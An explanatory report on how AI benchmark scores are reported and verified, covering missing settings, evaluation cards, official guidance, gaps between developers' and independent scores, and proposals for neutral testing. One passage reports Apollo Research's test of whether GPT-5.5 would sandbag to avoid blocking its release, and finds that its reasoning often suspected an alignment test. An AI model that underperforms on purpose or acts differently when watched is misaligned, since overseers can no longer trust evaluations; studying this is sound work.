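| Scorer | Marking rule, and the version of any grading model | Neither |
| Safeguards | Filters, fallback models and the treatment of refusals | Note, in part |
| Runs | How many, and how the evaluator combined them | Neither |
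| Error | Standard error or interval | Neither |

OpenAI or the leaderboard may publish other items elsewhere, but a reader who sees only the headline and the note can't tell how much of the 5.5 points came from the weights, the harness, the effort setting or luck.

A change in test settings can bias a score or only change how much it varies. Anthropic averaged five runs of SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. The extra runs made the newer score steadier but did not tend to raise it. Anthropic apparently also turned reasoning on between the two releases, which could have raised the score.

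### Schemes for reporting results

OpenAI's May 2026 guide lists the details that outside evaluators should report: the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget (turns, tokens, retries, time and cost), the elicitation methods, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking and contamination. The list leaves out the host, the test date and the standard error. Evaluators may withhold details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI's headline and note on Agents' Last Exam cover only a few of the listed details.

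Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card for anyone who submits an agent's score to a benchmark. Its seven parts cover execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logs, checks on the model's work, and permissions. In their filled-in example, the harness allows 50 steps of up to two minutes each, keeps the context under 32,000 tokens and retrieves the five most relevant earlier steps. The card has no entry for the model's own settings. For example, the paper's experiment capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, but this cap appears only in a separate table.

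Two other schemes collect results that already exist. Both come from a research coalition, and EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists its hosts as Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The first scheme, Every Eval Ever, is a file format and a public database with about 230,000 results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four blocks of information: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to read the score. Contributors can leave fields blank. Software converts results from popular testing packages and leaderboards into the format. When two results conflict, the database keeps both.

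The second scheme is for readers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with documentation about each benchmark and flags the gaps. Researchers see the missing fields by name, while other readers get plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Earlier schemes that relied on manual forms never spread widely. This one doesn't require evaluators to fill in a new form, but a card can be almost empty.

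### Official guidance

NIST published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators. A comment from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges NIST to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). By then NIST called the centre behind these guides CAISSI instead of CAISI.

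The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July guide on NIST's draft. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, so the guide isn't a common official standard for American and Chinese evaluators. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the exact version of their test code. It also recommends that they tune prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and report the score on a separate 20 to 30%.

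METR also separates tuning from testing, but the split makes the final score less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the final score would rest on about 40 to 60 of them. A score of 80% would then have a standard error of 5 to 6 points instead of 2.8. A larger benchmark would lose less precision, and the guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, which make up much of a modern release table, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

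The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network's guide, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result has to reflect the ability being tested, hold up in real use and stay the same when someone repeats the test. The chapter deals with serious risks, so a company could meet these requirements and still publish a capability table without naming the harness or giving error bars.

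A record can also go out of date when the product changes. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules use terms such as "material change" but rarely tie them to a measurable change in behaviour. They propose requiring a new evaluation after a large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, updated documentation after a drift in the model's answers, and a public log entry for a new system prompt, filter or routing rule. Their thresholds are only examples, and a company could keep its scores steady on the reference tests while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere.

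### What published scores leave out

Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the paper's main text gives 101,955). They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

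Companies that reported on their own models appeared to disclose the least. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

A blank field means the database lacks the information, but the developer may have published it in a footnote or a PDF. Anthropic, for example, has reported default sampling settings and maximum effort for SWE-bench Verified, and Google publishes a separate methods document for its recent Gemini models. The count of zero for developers therefore probably understates how much they disclose. IBM Research, describing the Every Eval Ever data, reports that model providers gave the temperature less than 25% of the time, a higher upper limit than the 6% that the cards imply. Providers named the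 platform that served the model only 2% of the time. By all these counts, most results reach readers without the settings.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Of the remaining pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. When they looked only at 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than 5%.

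The paper's headline figure of 51.9% describes a very small and unusual part of the data, so it doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is enough to exceed it. Even so, a disagreement rate this high is a good reason to distrust a small lead when the scores come from different organisations.

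### Developers' scores and independent ones

Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs to check whether developers exaggerate. It used eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different company.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
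| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so its row uses an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral endorsed. Six of the seven scores that companies reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the companies' favor, but that pattern could easily be chance.

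Epoch AI's check is better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. Its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly 4 to 6 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Because both used the same questions, a paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps. The check also covered only one model per company, which is a small sample. For an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI's GPQA score was 10 points below Anthropic's.

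Similar scores from developers and outside evaluators on GPQA-Diamond are weak evidence that their scores will also agree on tests with tools, because a GPQA run involves few choices they could make differently. For a coding agent, they also choose the harness, memory limits, running time and internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety's scores for GPT-5.4 were 3 to 7 points below OpenAI's, and SPAR found an average gap of 5 points across many benchmarks.

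Good records make scores repeatable. The Every Eval Ever team reran models on tasks from HELM, an established leaderboard, and compared the results in the team's common format. The results mostly matched, and the team could trace the mismatches to faults in the procedure. In an older case without such a record, Hugging Face had to investigate at length to discover that conflicting scores for one LLaMA model came from different testing software.

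### What independent evaluators lack

Outside evaluators often get access only after release, when the company's own scores have already shaped news coverage. Some safety evaluators get more access. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning, with METR and the safety lab Apollo Research. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail questions if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. With only the answers, Apollo would have seen a reassuring score and missed those signs.

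Evaluators also need servers that behave the same way throughout a test. Hosting arrangements limited the joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

Cost limits how much outsiders can check. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the results in its database would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 for each of roughly 230,000 results, but this leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. Ge and colleagues estimate that a full run of an agentic coding benchmark costs more than 200 times that per-result average.

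Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside tests. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though the company earned the highest percentage on the researchers' transparency scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a provider could apply to benchmarking. Together AI, a host, also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

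Providers have enforced such clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, and news reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. But the two companies are direct competitors, and independent testers do publish scores for all the leading companies' models. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, for instance, ranks models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and the firm runs every test itself. Nobody has counted the tests that researchers abandoned because of the terms.

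Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, evaluators might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude testing businesses such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, even though Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates and its rules for extracting answers.

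### Should a neutral body run the tests?

Under one proposal, neutral non-profits would run every benchmark whose results an AI company wants to publish with a model release. The company would choose the benchmarks and provide a nearly final model at least a week before launch. The non-profit would test the model by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the company wanted to use its own harness, the non-profit would report one score from that harness and another from the standard setup. AI companies, governments and donors would fund the non-profits, but no single funder would be indispensable, and the companies would hold no board seats.

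The model for independent AI testing is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers objected at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. AI companies have less reason to take part while customers accept the companies' own scores. Large buyers could change that by requiring independent scores before signing a contract.

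A week is short, since METR needs at least that long to test one model in one harness. If companies choose the benchmarks, they can still leave out the ones their models do badly on, so the organisation would need to test every model on a core set. It would also need a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get, which no provider currently offers.

Dependence on company funding is harder to fix. Keeping AI companies off a testing organisation's board wouldn't make it independent if together they supplied most of its money, because they might all prefer easier tests or later publication. Financial auditors have long depended on fees from the companies they audit. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors, and AI testers might need similar supervision.

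Government funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on companies but could bring in political interests, as Chinese critics of American assessments point out. It also doesn't guarantee openness. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House hadn't released the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Without these details, outsiders can't compare a score from such a test with any other.

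NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is closer to the proposal. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* adds that models have no access to the test data in advance and that the first tests are for models that handle both images and text. Withholding the data protects against contamination, but the programme doesn't yet cover the coding and agent scores that lead most release tables.

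### Disclosure or standard conditions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their harnesses instead of all using the same one, partly because a fixed harness slows improvement. They concede that disclosure alone may not stop companies from picking a harness to make a model look good. A company could try ten harnesses, fully describe the one that scored highest and not mention the other nine. Registering the harness before the test would prevent this, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks they examined.

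Disclosure also can't make two different setups equivalent. With complete records for the invented model Heron, a reader would know why its two scores differed, but not how a rival model would have done in either setup.

The international network's guide suggests always scoring every model the same way, but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Companies could then keep publishing scores from their best setup, with a full record. They would need a second score, from standard conditions, only when they claimed to beat a rival. For an agentic coding benchmark, that would add perhaps a few hundred dollars per run, which is little for a company launching a new model but a burden for the outsiders who now do most of this work.
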